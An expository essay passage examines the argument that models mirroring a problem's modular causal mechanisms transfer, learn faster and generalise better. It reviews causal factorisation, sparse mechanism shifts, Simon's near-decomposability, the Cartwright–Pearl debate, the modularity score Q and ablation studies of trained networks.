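# Do models that learn the modular causal structure of a problem keep it across related tasks, learn faster and generalise better?

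## The argument and the causal ideas it rests on

Causal modularity is the idea that a system consists of separate mechanisms, each of which sets one quantity from its direct causes, and that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Machine-learning researchers took the idea from economics, statistics and the philosophy of science because it seemed to offer a remedy for models' well-known difficulty with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A model that fits examples from one source usually predicts well on new examples from that source, but it can do badly when the source changes.

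The best-known statement of the remedy comes from a review by seven researchers, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. They start from infants, who learn early that objects persist and behave consistently, and who then reuse that knowledge in one new task after another. Suppose a model's internal parts corresponded to physical mechanisms in the same way. Many of the parts would then behave alike across tasks, and in a new setting the model might have to adapt only a few of them. It "should thus require fewer examples", they conclude. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

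1. Phenomena consist of separable mechanisms.
2. Related tasks share most of their mechanisms and differ in few.
3. A model can come to mirror the mechanisms in its own parts.
4. Hence the structure it has learned should persist from one related task to the next.
5. Hence it should need less training on the new task, since only the parts for the altered mechanisms need any.
6. Hence it should generalise better, that is, succeed more often on data unlike its training data.

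Steps 1 and 2 are about the world, step 3 is about learning, and the remaining three are predictions that an experiment could contradict. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) later lists much the same reasoning as one main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling. It says that after a shift, a causal model needs changes only in places, whereas a non-causal one needs fine-tuning throughout. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a looser version of the argument that doesn't involve causes, crediting modularity in general with efficient learning and strong generalisation. Modularity here means a pattern of wiring with strong connections inside each subsystem and weak ones between subsystems. A network could be wired this way without any of its parts matching a mechanism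 in the world.

### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For rain and umbrellas the graph has a single arrow, from rain to umbrella. In the standard theory the arrows may not form a loop. Schölkopf and colleagues write each variable as the output of an assignment,

X<sub>i</sub> := f<sub>i</sub>(causes of X<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>),

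where U<sub>i</sub> is a random term that stands for everything the graph leaves out, and the random terms are independent of one another. From these assumptions it follows that the joint probability of all the variables splits into a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>) = ∏<sub>i</sub> P(X<sub>i</sub> | causes of X<sub>i</sub>).

This is the causal factorisation, and each factor is a mechanism. For a variable with no causes in the graph, the factor is its unconditional probability. Probability theory allows many other factorisations of the same joint distribution, one for each ordering of the variables, but in general only the causal one has factors that correspond to the mechanisms.

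A numerical example shows why that matters. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days in a town, and a resident carries an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. The climate then turns wetter and it rains on half of all days, but the resident's habits stay the same.

| Probability of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| an umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
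| an umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| an umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| rain, given an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The top three rows give the causal factorisation, P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain), and the bottom three give the same information in the opposite order, P(umbrella) × P(rain | umbrella). When the climate changes, only one number changes in the top rows, but all three change in the bottom rows. Before the change, a model that stored the bottom rows would have predicted just as well as one that stored the top rows. Afterwards, it has to relearn three numbers instead of one, which illustrates the claim that models with the causal factorisation adapt faster.

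An intervention is a change from outside that replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. A soft intervention alters the function or the random term, but the variable's causes still have some effect. The wetter climate is a soft intervention on rain. An order to close all umbrellas would be a hard intervention on umbrellas, and would cut the arrow that leads into them. Schölkopf and colleagues use rain and umbrellas to distinguish seeing from doing. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain. A table of joint frequencies can't distinguish seeing from doing, because it records how often things occur together but not what causes what. In causal terms, a distribution shift results from one or more interventions, intended or not.

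### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues connect the factors to steps 1 and 2 through a further assumption, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, because the factorisation alone does not imply any connection. The principle holds that the process behind the data consists of autonomous modules, or mechanisms. Changing one mechanism, P(X<sub>i</sub> | causes of X<sub>i</sub>), does not change any of the others, and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about the rest. They make the second condition exact by treating each mechanism as a string of bits and counting two mechanisms as independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

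Mechanisms can be independent even when their variables are correlated. Rain and umbrella use, for example, are strongly correlated, but their mechanisms may be independent because what determines the weather has no bearing on how people respond to it.

Their real-world example uses altitude and average temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so the joint data for the two countries look different. But the way altitude sets temperature should be much the same in both, and a model that learned it from the Austrian stations could keep it for the Swiss ones. They call the conditional distribution of temperature given altitude only "(close to) invariant", and they extend the point to interventions cautiously.

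Schölkopf and colleagues' version of step 2 is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They propose that small changes in a distribution tend to show up "in a sparse or local way" among the factors of the causal factorisation, and should usually not affect all of them at once. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) gives a formal version, which requires only that at least one mechanism change and at least one stay the same. This is weaker than requiring that only a few change. In a system of ten variables, a change to nine of the ten mechanisms would qualify, and a model facing it would have little to reuse.

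Sparsity is consistent with independence but does not follow from it. Schölkopf and colleagues call sparsity a consequence of independence in their introduction, but where they state the idea itself they say only that it is "consistent with" the principle. Suppose ten mechanisms change independently, each with a 10 per cent probability on a move to a new task. On average one changes, and all ten change together about once in ten billion moves. If the probability is 90 per cent, nine change on average, and all ten change in roughly a third of moves. The mechanisms are equally independent in both cases. Independence makes coordinated change unlikely, but it does not determine how often mechanisms change, which is the subject of step 2.

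*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a physical reason to doubt that causal mechanisms change in coordination. Suppose X causes Y. For P(Y) to change while P(X | Y) stayed fixed, both the distribution of X and the mechanism from X to Y would have to change, in exactly the right proportions. In the paper's example, a child chooses where on a toy track to release a ball (X), and a light barrier measures the ball's speed (Y). Replacing the child changes the starting positions, while moving the light barrier changes how position determines measured speed. If these two changes are made for unrelated reasons, they will probably not match closely enough to keep P(X | Y) fixed. This is a good reason to expect that when only one factor of the joint distribution changes, it is a causal one, P(X) or P(Y | X). The argument does not include an estimate of how often both causal factors change together.

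Recent work still assumes sparsity. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies a causal model to social surveys. The model's prior, its expectation before it sees data, gives each mechanism a small expected chance of shifting in any new domain. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that mechanisms shift independently and that each has a probability below one half of differing between two contexts. In support, it gives the example that biological experiments usually target one feature at a time, but this reflects how biologists design experiments and is a weak guide to the shifts that affect a deployed model. The same paper separates intrinsic shifts, in the mechanisms themselves, from the shifts an analyst observes when some common causes are hidden or the data come from a selected sample. The distinction matters because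 a model, like an analyst, has only the variables available to it, and a change in one hidden cause can show up as changes in several visible relations.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The classic source for the idea that the world is made of loosely connected parts is Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon observed that complex systems tend to be hierarchies of subsystems, and that interactions are generally stronger within subsystems than between them. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run.

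His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls and good but imperfect insulation between its rooms. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have reached about the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In a matrix of the heat-flow rates between cubicles, with cubicles of the same room listed side by side, the large entries all sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are zero or close to it.

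Simon also used a parable of two watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common. Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. If there is a one per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus completes about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Tempus therefore takes roughly four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. Complex systems that form through stable intermediate stages have time to arise, so we should expect the complex systems we find to be of this kind.

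The parable lends some support to step 1, that phenomena have separable parts. It lends less to step 2, because although Hora's watch has stable subassemblies, nothing in the story implies that next year's model will differ from this year's in only one of them. Near-decomposability concerns how strongly and how quickly parts interact, and the independence it gives is approximate and temporary. Schölkopf and colleagues trace their hypothesis to a different idea of Simon's, the invariance criterion, which holds that the true causal structure is the one that stays the same as background conditions change.

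Simon acknowledged that near-decomposability is a strong property and that vanishingly few conceivable systems have it. He still thought that nature was full of systems that do, and proposed an "empty world hypothesis", that most things connect only weakly with most other things. He noted one exception in economics, where consumption links strongly to almost every other sector. He also left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it "appears hierarchic" because we miss the parts that are not. His evolutionary argument persuaded him that the first was at least half the truth. The same doubt applies to the textbook examples of causal modularity, which people chose partly because they could understand them.

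### Whether mechanisms can change one at a time

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs underlies much of the formalism above, uses a condition that makes step 1 more precise. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* describes it as requiring that the probability of a variable given its causes stay the same under any intervention on variables other than these. Philosophers of causation have debated whether every causal system must satisfy something like this condition.

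The causal Markov condition, which justifies the causal factorisation, holds that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that anyone who thinks of a cause as a means of changing its effect is already committed to this condition, and could reject it only by giving up that idea of causation. Cartwright (2007), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, describes a central thesis of theirs as the claim that our concept of a causal law implies that each separate effect must be independently manipulable.

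In *Modularity*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2001) answers with the example of a toaster whose lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so the lever's movement causes the rack's movement. While the toaster works as designed, there is no room for another cause that could move the rack separately from the lever.

Cartwright's other example, which bears more directly on learning, is the carburettor, the device that mixes fuel and air in older car engines. In *Causation*, she sets out four laws for part of it, which govern the gas in the chamber, the airflow, the gas leaving the emulsion tube, and the air pressure. The coefficients in all four depend on the geometry of the chamber, so changing any one law means redesigning the chamber, which changes the other laws too. A good engineer deliberately makes one shape serve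 several purposes, because a separate physical mechanism for each causal connection would waste space and materials.

Cartwright reports and disputes a defence by Daniel Hausman. He argues that the full cause of anything includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, so two effects with the same main cause will rarely have the same full cause, and the factors they don't share provide a way to change each effect separately. Cartwright replies that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas the defence needs a factor that changes the effect while the relation holds. She counts helping factors, such as the bolt, as part of what makes this the particular toaster it is. In her view, they explain why the toaster has the laws it does, so they are not further causes operating under those laws.

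Pearl (2007) disagrees in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, using the example of two falling objects whose accelerations obey a<sub>1</sub> = g and a<sub>2</sub> = g. The equations share a parameter, and nobody can alter gravity for one object alone. But anyone can catch the first object, which replaces its equation with a<sub>1</sub> = 0 and leaves the second object falling. In the same way, a flow regulator at the emulsion tube would fix the outflow of gas without changing the chamber's geometry. He argues that an intervention overrides an equation and can do so without changing its parameters. He adds that the mathematics only requires replacing the equation symbolically, whether or not anyone can carry out the intervention in practice.

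The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cartwright accepts that questions about single interventions have clear answers in modular systems, but she holds that many systems are not modular. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged that her comments had exposed gaps in their argument and set out to rebuild it. Boone, a later defender of modularity, looks at knockout experiments, in which biologists disable one component and sometimes find that the system keeps working. He attributes many cases of this robustness to feedback, where critics had seen a failure of modularity. His explanation may well save modularity as a methodological principle, but it creates a problem for the machine-learning argument, because feedback is a loop and the causal factorisation assumes a graph without loops.

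Pearl's reply shows that one can define the replacement of a single mechanism even where mechanisms share a physical basis. The argument about learning also depends on an empirical claim, that most changes from one task to the next are replacements of this kind. Adding a flow regulator to the carburettor changes one relation, and a model could keep the rest, but widening the chamber may change all four laws at once. One could make this change sparse by adding the chamber's geometry to the graph as a variable, so that the redesign counts as a single upstream change. But a model can use that variable only if its training data include chambers of different shapes. Whether a shift is sparse therefore depends on which variables the model has and how much they varied in training. Schölkopf and colleagues accept a related point, that the appropriate level of detail for the variables depends on the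 tasks and the data.

### Several graphs for the same data

Step 3 requires a model to mirror the mechanisms, but the data often do not reveal them. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues note that the frequencies of storks and human births are correlated across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, the two frequencies are not enough to distinguish these three causal graphs, because each can produce the same joint distribution.

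More variables help, but only up to a point. The chain X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub> and its reverse both imply that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are independent once X<sub>2</sub> is known, and neither implies any other independence that would distinguish them. Such graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class. All members of a class connect the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unconnected variables point into a third, but their other arrows can differ in direction. When three variables all connect to one another, as Perry and colleagues point out, observational data from an unchanging distribution cannot settle the direction of any arrow. More data of the same kind would not help. Settling the directions requires either an experiment or an assumption, for instance about the mathematical form of the mechanisms.

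Distribution shifts can reveal causal direction. Perry and colleagues prove that if X<sub>1</sub> causes X<sub>2</sub> and either of the two mechanisms changes, then both factors of the backward factorisation change. An observer who knows that only one mechanism changed can therefore identify the causal direction by checking which factorisation has only one changed factor. The umbrella table gives an example. If both mechanisms change, this comparison doesn't reveal the direction. For larger systems, they propose scoring each candidate graph by the number of its factors that change, totalled over all pairs of environments. The true graph has the lowest possible score, and given enough environments in which few mechanisms change, it is, with high probability, the only graph with that score.

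The result holds only if, within each environment, there are no hidden common causes and no two effects cancel so exactly that a real dependence disappears from the data. The causal arrows must also stay the same across environments while the strengths and forms of the mechanisms vary. Even then, the result is hard to use as support for the six-step argument, because the method selects the graph under which the fewest mechanisms changed. A finding that few mechanisms changed under that graph is therefore partly a product of the method. Independent evidence for step 2 has to come from systems whose graph is already known, or from experiments where the researchers know what they altered.

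## What makes a trained network modular

Step 3 of the argument requires a model to have parts that correspond to the world's mechanisms, but "part" can mean two things in a neural network. The network consists of many simple units, often called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of other units' outputs, applies a fixed curve called an activation function, and passes on the result. The weights are among the network's parameters. A part can be a group of units connected densely to one another and sparsely to the rest, which is structural modularity, or modularity in Salatiello's sense. A part can also be whatever carries out a particular function. A network is functionally modular if it has separable parts that each serve one function, so that disabling one part impairs only that function.

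"Modular" has a third sense, which describes mechanisms in the world, and modularity in this sense guarantees neither of the other two. Programmers usually fix a network's wiring before training, and they can connect every unit to every other even when the problem divides cleanly into two parts.

A network's separable functions, like its modular wiring, need not match the problem's causal mechanisms. In the rain and umbrella example, a network could store P(umbrella) in one part and P(rain | umbrella) in another, and an engineer might be able to remove either part without damaging the other. The network would then be functionally modular, but neither part would correspond to a mechanism, and both would need retraining when the climate turned wetter.

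How wiring relates to function is harder to settle by reasoning alone, and an experiment on it needs a measure of each.

### Measuring the wiring

The usual measure of structural modularity is a number called Q, which *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) traces to work by the physicists Newman and Girvan in 2004. Someone first divides the network's nodes into groups. Q is then the fraction of connections that fall inside the groups, minus the fraction one would expect if the connections were random but every node kept the number it has. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) writes it as a sum over the groups:

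Q = ∑<sub>k</sub> [ l<sub>k</sub>/M − (d<sub>k</sub>/2M)<sup>2</sup> ]

M is the number of connections in the network, l<sub>k</sub> is the number inside group k, and d<sub>k</sub> is the number of connection ends attached to nodes in group k. There are 2M ends, so if they were paired at random, a connection would have both ends in group k with a probability of about (d<sub>k</sub>/2M)<sup>2</sup>.

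Take two triangles joined by a single edge, which makes seven edges and fourteen ends. If each triangle is a group, each has three internal edges and seven ends, so

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)<sup>2</sup>) = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

Moving the node at one end of the joining edge into the other triangle's group lowers Q to about 0.12. Putting all six nodes into one group gives exactly 0, because the actual and expected numbers of edges inside the group are then equal. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* treats this zero value as an axiom. Q is therefore highest of the three for the obvious division into two triangles.

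Q has several known weaknesses. It can miss small groups in large networks. Suppose the same two triangles, still joined only to each other, belong to a network with 25 edges in total. The expected number of edges between them is 7 × 7 / 50, slightly less than one, so the single real edge is more than expected by chance, and merging the triangles raises Q. A search for the division with the highest Q will also find high-scoring groups even in a network whose connections are random, so a high maximum is weak evidence of real modules. Scores are hard to compare across networks because the highest possible value depends on the number of groups, being 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.9 for ten. Finally, this basic form of Q counts all connections equally, although a trained network's weights may range from negligible to decisive.

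### Measuring the function

Researchers can find out what a part of a network does by disabling it and seeing which abilities suffer. This is called ablation, and it is the counterpart of studying patients with brain injuries. One ablation is rarely enough to show that a part is specialised. If disabling part A ruins performance on task 1 and leaves task 2 intact, part A may be specialised for task 1, or task 1 may just be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would ruin it first. If disabling part B ruins task 2 and leaves task 1 intact, fragility can't explain both results, because task 1 would have to be both more and less fragile than task 2. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes this pattern, called a double dissociation, as neuroscience's gold standard for modularity.

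Recording activity is easier than ablation but less reliable. Saha and colleagues trained ten networks on noisy motion and colour signals to report whichever one a cue selected. In each network they found the single direction of activity that best predicted the motion signal, and it accounted for about 77 per cent of the signal's variation. Yet deleting that direction changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on it even though it carried information about motion.

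Ablation can mislead too. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) cites work which found that single-lesion studies, including double dissociations, can give biased results. If two parts are redundant, so that either can do the job, disabling either one alone does no visible harm, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

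There is also the question of what to disable. Suppose a network computes two quantities, a and b, and stores them in two units as mixtures:

u<sub>1</sub> = (a + b)/√2 and u<sub>2</sub> = (a − b)/√2.

Later stages of the network recover a as (u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and b as (u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>)/√2. The state of the two units is a point in a plane, and a varies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 while b varies along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. If a = 3 and b = 1, the various deletions give these results:

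| Deleted | a as recovered | b as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 |
| unit 1 | 1 | −1 |
| unit 2 | 2 | 2 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |
| direction (1, −1)/√2 | 3 | 0 |

Deleting either unit corrupts both quantities, so an experimenter who tests units one at a time will conclude that the network mixes its functions. Deleting either diagonal direction removes one quantity and leaves the other exact, which is a perfect double dissociation. Whether a network counts as functionally modular therefore depends partly on what the experimenter counts as a part.

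### When modular wiring fails to produce modular function

Béna and Goodman built about the simplest network in which wiring and function could come apart. It has two modules of 25 units each. The units in a module all connect to one another, and they feed back into one another over several time steps, which makes the network recurrent. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction exists. The fraction of all connections that lie inside a module is then 1/(1 + p), against an expected one half, so

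Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

With no connections between the modules Q would be 0.5, and with all of them it is 0.

Each of the two modules receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The work divides easily between the modules, because each can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other, the parity of the other digit. If separable problems and matching wiring were enough to produce specialised modules, they should do so here.

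To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and asked in three ways how closely each module was tied to each digit:

- **Probing.** They trained a second network to identify a digit from one module's activity alone. A specialised module should reveal its own digit and little about the other.
- **Ablation.** They trained a shared readout to identify the digits from both modules' activity, then blanked out one module. Only the recognition of its own digit should suffer.
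- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed. A specialised module should hardly react to changes in the digit it doesn't handle.

For each measure, a combined score runs from 0, when the modules do not differ in which digit they favour, to 1, when each handles one digit exclusively.

By all three measures, specialisation was weak even at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q approached its ceiling of 0.5. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 connections in each direction, for a task that requires one bit. Training rewards correct answers and does not penalise a module for sending more than it has to. Test accuracy rose as the connections became denser. Béna and Goodman conclude that structural modularity "does not in general guarantee functional specialization".

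*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), the earlier version of the paper, described this more favourably. It said that imposing modular wiring was "sufficient to induce functional modularity", though only at extreme levels. The networks had 100 units per module, and two of the three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible connections existed. The third measure, which the later version replaced with ablation, began to rise at about 0.4. The pattern of results barely changed between the versions, but the later wording describes it better, because few people who call a network modular have such extreme sparsity in mind.

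The published version also finds that modules specialise more when they are small, have few connections between them, or receive separate inputs. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing once a module was too small to recognise two digits by itself.

Modularity also depends on the environment. Béna and Goodman made the two digits increasingly likely to be equal, much as a horse is more likely than a car to appear against a green background. A strong enough correlation prevented specialisation, since one digit then revealed the other. This complicates the causal argument, because independent mechanisms can produce strongly correlated variables, such as rain and umbrella use, and networks may fail to form separate modules for them.

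Specialisation also changed while the networks were running, which a single score for a network can hide. In networks with many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, both modules started to specialise in it, and the second module switched to its own digit once that digit appeared.

These are small networks on an artificial task, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that modular wiring is sufficient for specialisation, and this one is strong because the task was designed to favour specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) supports the same conclusion, reporting that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles. It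 proposes making groups of units compete for inputs instead, and finds that the groups' activity comes to correlate with classes of input, with almost no loss of accuracy. Correlation is weaker evidence of function than ablation, as the motion and colour networks illustrate.

### Modules that no single unit reveals

Béna and Goodman tested only the two modules they had built in, and they note that a function could be specialised yet spread across both. Saha and colleagues looked for such functions in networks without built-in modules. They distinguish three levels of functional modularity, which differ in how freely one may change the axes before dividing the network into parts.

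Unit-level modularity requires different functions to occupy different units. Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation of the axes first, as in the example with a and b. Linear modularity also allows stretching and shearing, within a limit, which matters when two functions lie along directions that are not at right angles. Removing only a or only b requires deleting exactly the direction along which it varies, but rotated axes are always perpendicular, so no rotation can line up with both directions. Each definition is looser than the one before it, so a network that is modular by unit is also modular by rotation and by linear map.

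At each level, the procedure splits a network's activity into three subspaces: one for task A, one for task B, and a residual for everything else. An optimiser adjusts the split until a simple readout can perform task A from the first subspace and task B from the second. To ablate a subspace, the experimenters run the network on new trials and, at every time step, set the activity in that subspace to zero, convert the result back to the original units, and let the network continue.

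They score the outcome with a double-dissociation index. Each ablation has an intended effect, the drop in accuracy on its own task, and a side effect, the drop on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that is negative. In the networks for motion and colour, both tasks started at about 87 per cent accuracy. Deleting the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 51 per cent and colour accuracy to 84. Deleting the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 56 per cent and motion accuracy to 85. The smaller intended drop is 0.31 and the larger side effect 0.04, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. That is a large effect, because guessing scores 50 per cent and a network reduced to guessing loses only 37 points. Dividing the same networks by unit or by rotation gave an index close to zero.

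The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units trained on 11 cognitive tasks at once, a design that Yang and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2019. Saha and colleagues trained one version with the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative and can grow without limit, and another with tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units were active mainly in one task or the other, compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from this kind of evidence that tanh networks lack modules.

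| Level | Freedom allowed | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | assign units to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | rotate the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | rotate, stretch and shear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating directions reveals fairly clear modules that ablating units does not. A more thorough search for the best assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so a poor choice of units does not explain the difference. The softplus scores are probably near the highest possible. An answer within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct, so a network that answered in random directions would be right a fifth of the time, which means the index could hardly exceed 0.8.

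This result supplies the missing inference from a network's function to its wiring. A network can keep two functions separate even when the same units serve both and nobody built a division into its connections.

### Whether a flexible map could manufacture the modules

A linear map on 256 units has more than 65,000 adjustable parameters. With that many, an optimiser might be able to split almost any network into two parts that pass the test, in which case the modules would be a product of the method. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this.

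The same procedure failed to produce modules for pairs of tasks that overlap. One pair combined comparing two stimuli with comparing them across a delay, which also requires memory. Another combined the simple comparison with a version in which the network must ignore distracting stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs reached only 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. If the procedure could create modules regardless of the tasks, it should have done so here too.

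The other controls used the ten motion and colour networks, where the fitted maps scored 0.26 on average. For each map, the experimenters generated 100 random ones with the same amount of stretching but a random orientation, and these averaged 0.0009. They also shuffled the correct answers and fitted the maps again, which gave 0.01. No random or shuffled map scored as high as the real one for its network. Together, the controls make it unlikely that the fitting alone produced the scores. The random maps would be weak evidence on their own because they were not optimised, but the maps fitted to shuffled answers were optimised and still scored far lower than the real ones.

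The optimiser is given both tasks in advance and searches for a split that serves them. At intervals during the fitting, the procedure also saves whichever version shows the largest selective drops in accuracy, so it partly selects for the outcome it is meant to detect. It can show that a network contains a clean division between two named functions, but not that this division is the network's natural one, or that someone who didn't know the functions could find it. It also doesn't always find the best division. For the softplus networks, the table lists a score of 0.70 for linear maps and 0.73 for rotations, but every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear score must be at least as high as the best rotation score.

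The two blocks don't contain everything their tasks need, either. Deleting the residual block, which lies outside both, from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to 72 per cent. The two tasks probably share some of the residual block.

The evidence from larger networks comes from retrieval tests. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested, for example, whether an input's nearest neighbours in one subspace share its content and its nearest neighbours in the other share its style, although their abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation. After a linear map, the style subspace of one image model, Swin Base, was 16 times as good as the content subspace at finding images in the same style. After a rotation it was 7 times as good, and when the subspaces were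 groups of units the two were about equal. ResNets, an older family of image models, showed little separation at any level. Retrieval shows where information is, and Saha and colleagues name ablation of these models as a next step.

Overlapping tasks also make it harder to use the index to test the causal argument, which concerns related tasks that by definition share most of their mechanisms. A perfectly modular network might have one part that compares stimuli and another that remembers them. The plain comparison needs only the first part, while the delayed comparison needs both. Disabling the memory part harms only the delayed comparison, but disabling the comparison part harms both tasks, so the index is zero even though the network is perfectly modular. A double dissociation can reveal only parts that the two tasks do not share, whereas the savings predicted by the causal argument would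 come from the shared parts.

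## Whether ordinary training finds the modules

A network could mirror the parts of its task by keeping different operations in different weights (separation), by using the same weights whenever an operation recurs (reuse), or both. A double dissociation tests only for separation, but the savings predicted in step 5 also depend on reuse. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested ordinary networks for separation and reuse.

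Filan and colleagues had already found structural modules in trained networks by clustering neurons according to their connections. Csordás and colleagues object that these may not be functional modules. They also argue that neurons are the wrong units to group, because a neuron does little more than carry signals, while the weights do the computing. Two operations can pass through the same neurons and still use different weights.

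### Finding a subtask's weights with a mask

Their method starts with a network that has already learned the whole task. They freeze its weights and attach a switch b<sub>i</sub> to each weight w<sub>i</sub>. The switch is either 1 or 0, and the network runs with w<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> in place of w<sub>i</sub>. A trainable number l<sub>i</sub> sets the probability that the switch is on:

P(b<sub>i</sub> = 1) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−l<sub>i</sub></sup>).

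This probability starts at 0.9. They then train only the l<sub>i</sub>, on examples of a single subtask, to minimise

error on the subtask + α ∑<sub>i</sub> l<sub>i</sub>.

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so a switch tends to stay on only if the subtask needs its weight. At the end, the weights whose switches are more likely on than off form the subnetwork for that subtask. The switches are all-or-nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes. Inverting the mask ablates the subnetwork's individual weights, rather than whole units, and leaves everything else running.

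### Separation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues tested for separation by training networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. They concluded that networks tend somewhat to use different weights for different operations, though perhaps not enough to prevent interference between them.

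For reuse, they gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked for a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. A single adder in the middle of the network would have been enough for both sums. They tested a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a form of memory. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Weights left on | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
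|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| only those for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| all except those for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

Computing a + b does not require the weights that bring in c and d, so its mask drops them. Accuracy on the second sum then falls to 1 per cent, the level of guessing, whatever the middle of the network looks like. The informative entries are therefore the 94 and the 100. Removing every weight that the first sum needs leaves the second sum almost intact, so the two sums can share very little. By the standard of double dissociation, these networks are close to perfectly modular, yet they have learned addition twice and would have to relearn it twice if the rule for addition changed.

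The same thing happened when the experimenters shuffled the pixels in images of handwritten digits differently for each new task. Only the first layer has to change to undo a shuffle, and they reset that layer each time so that it could. The later layers still shared few weights between tasks until the network ran out of unused ones. Sharing rose in the later layers when the experimenters biased new masks strongly towards weights already in use, but this required knowing in advance that the tasks had something in common.

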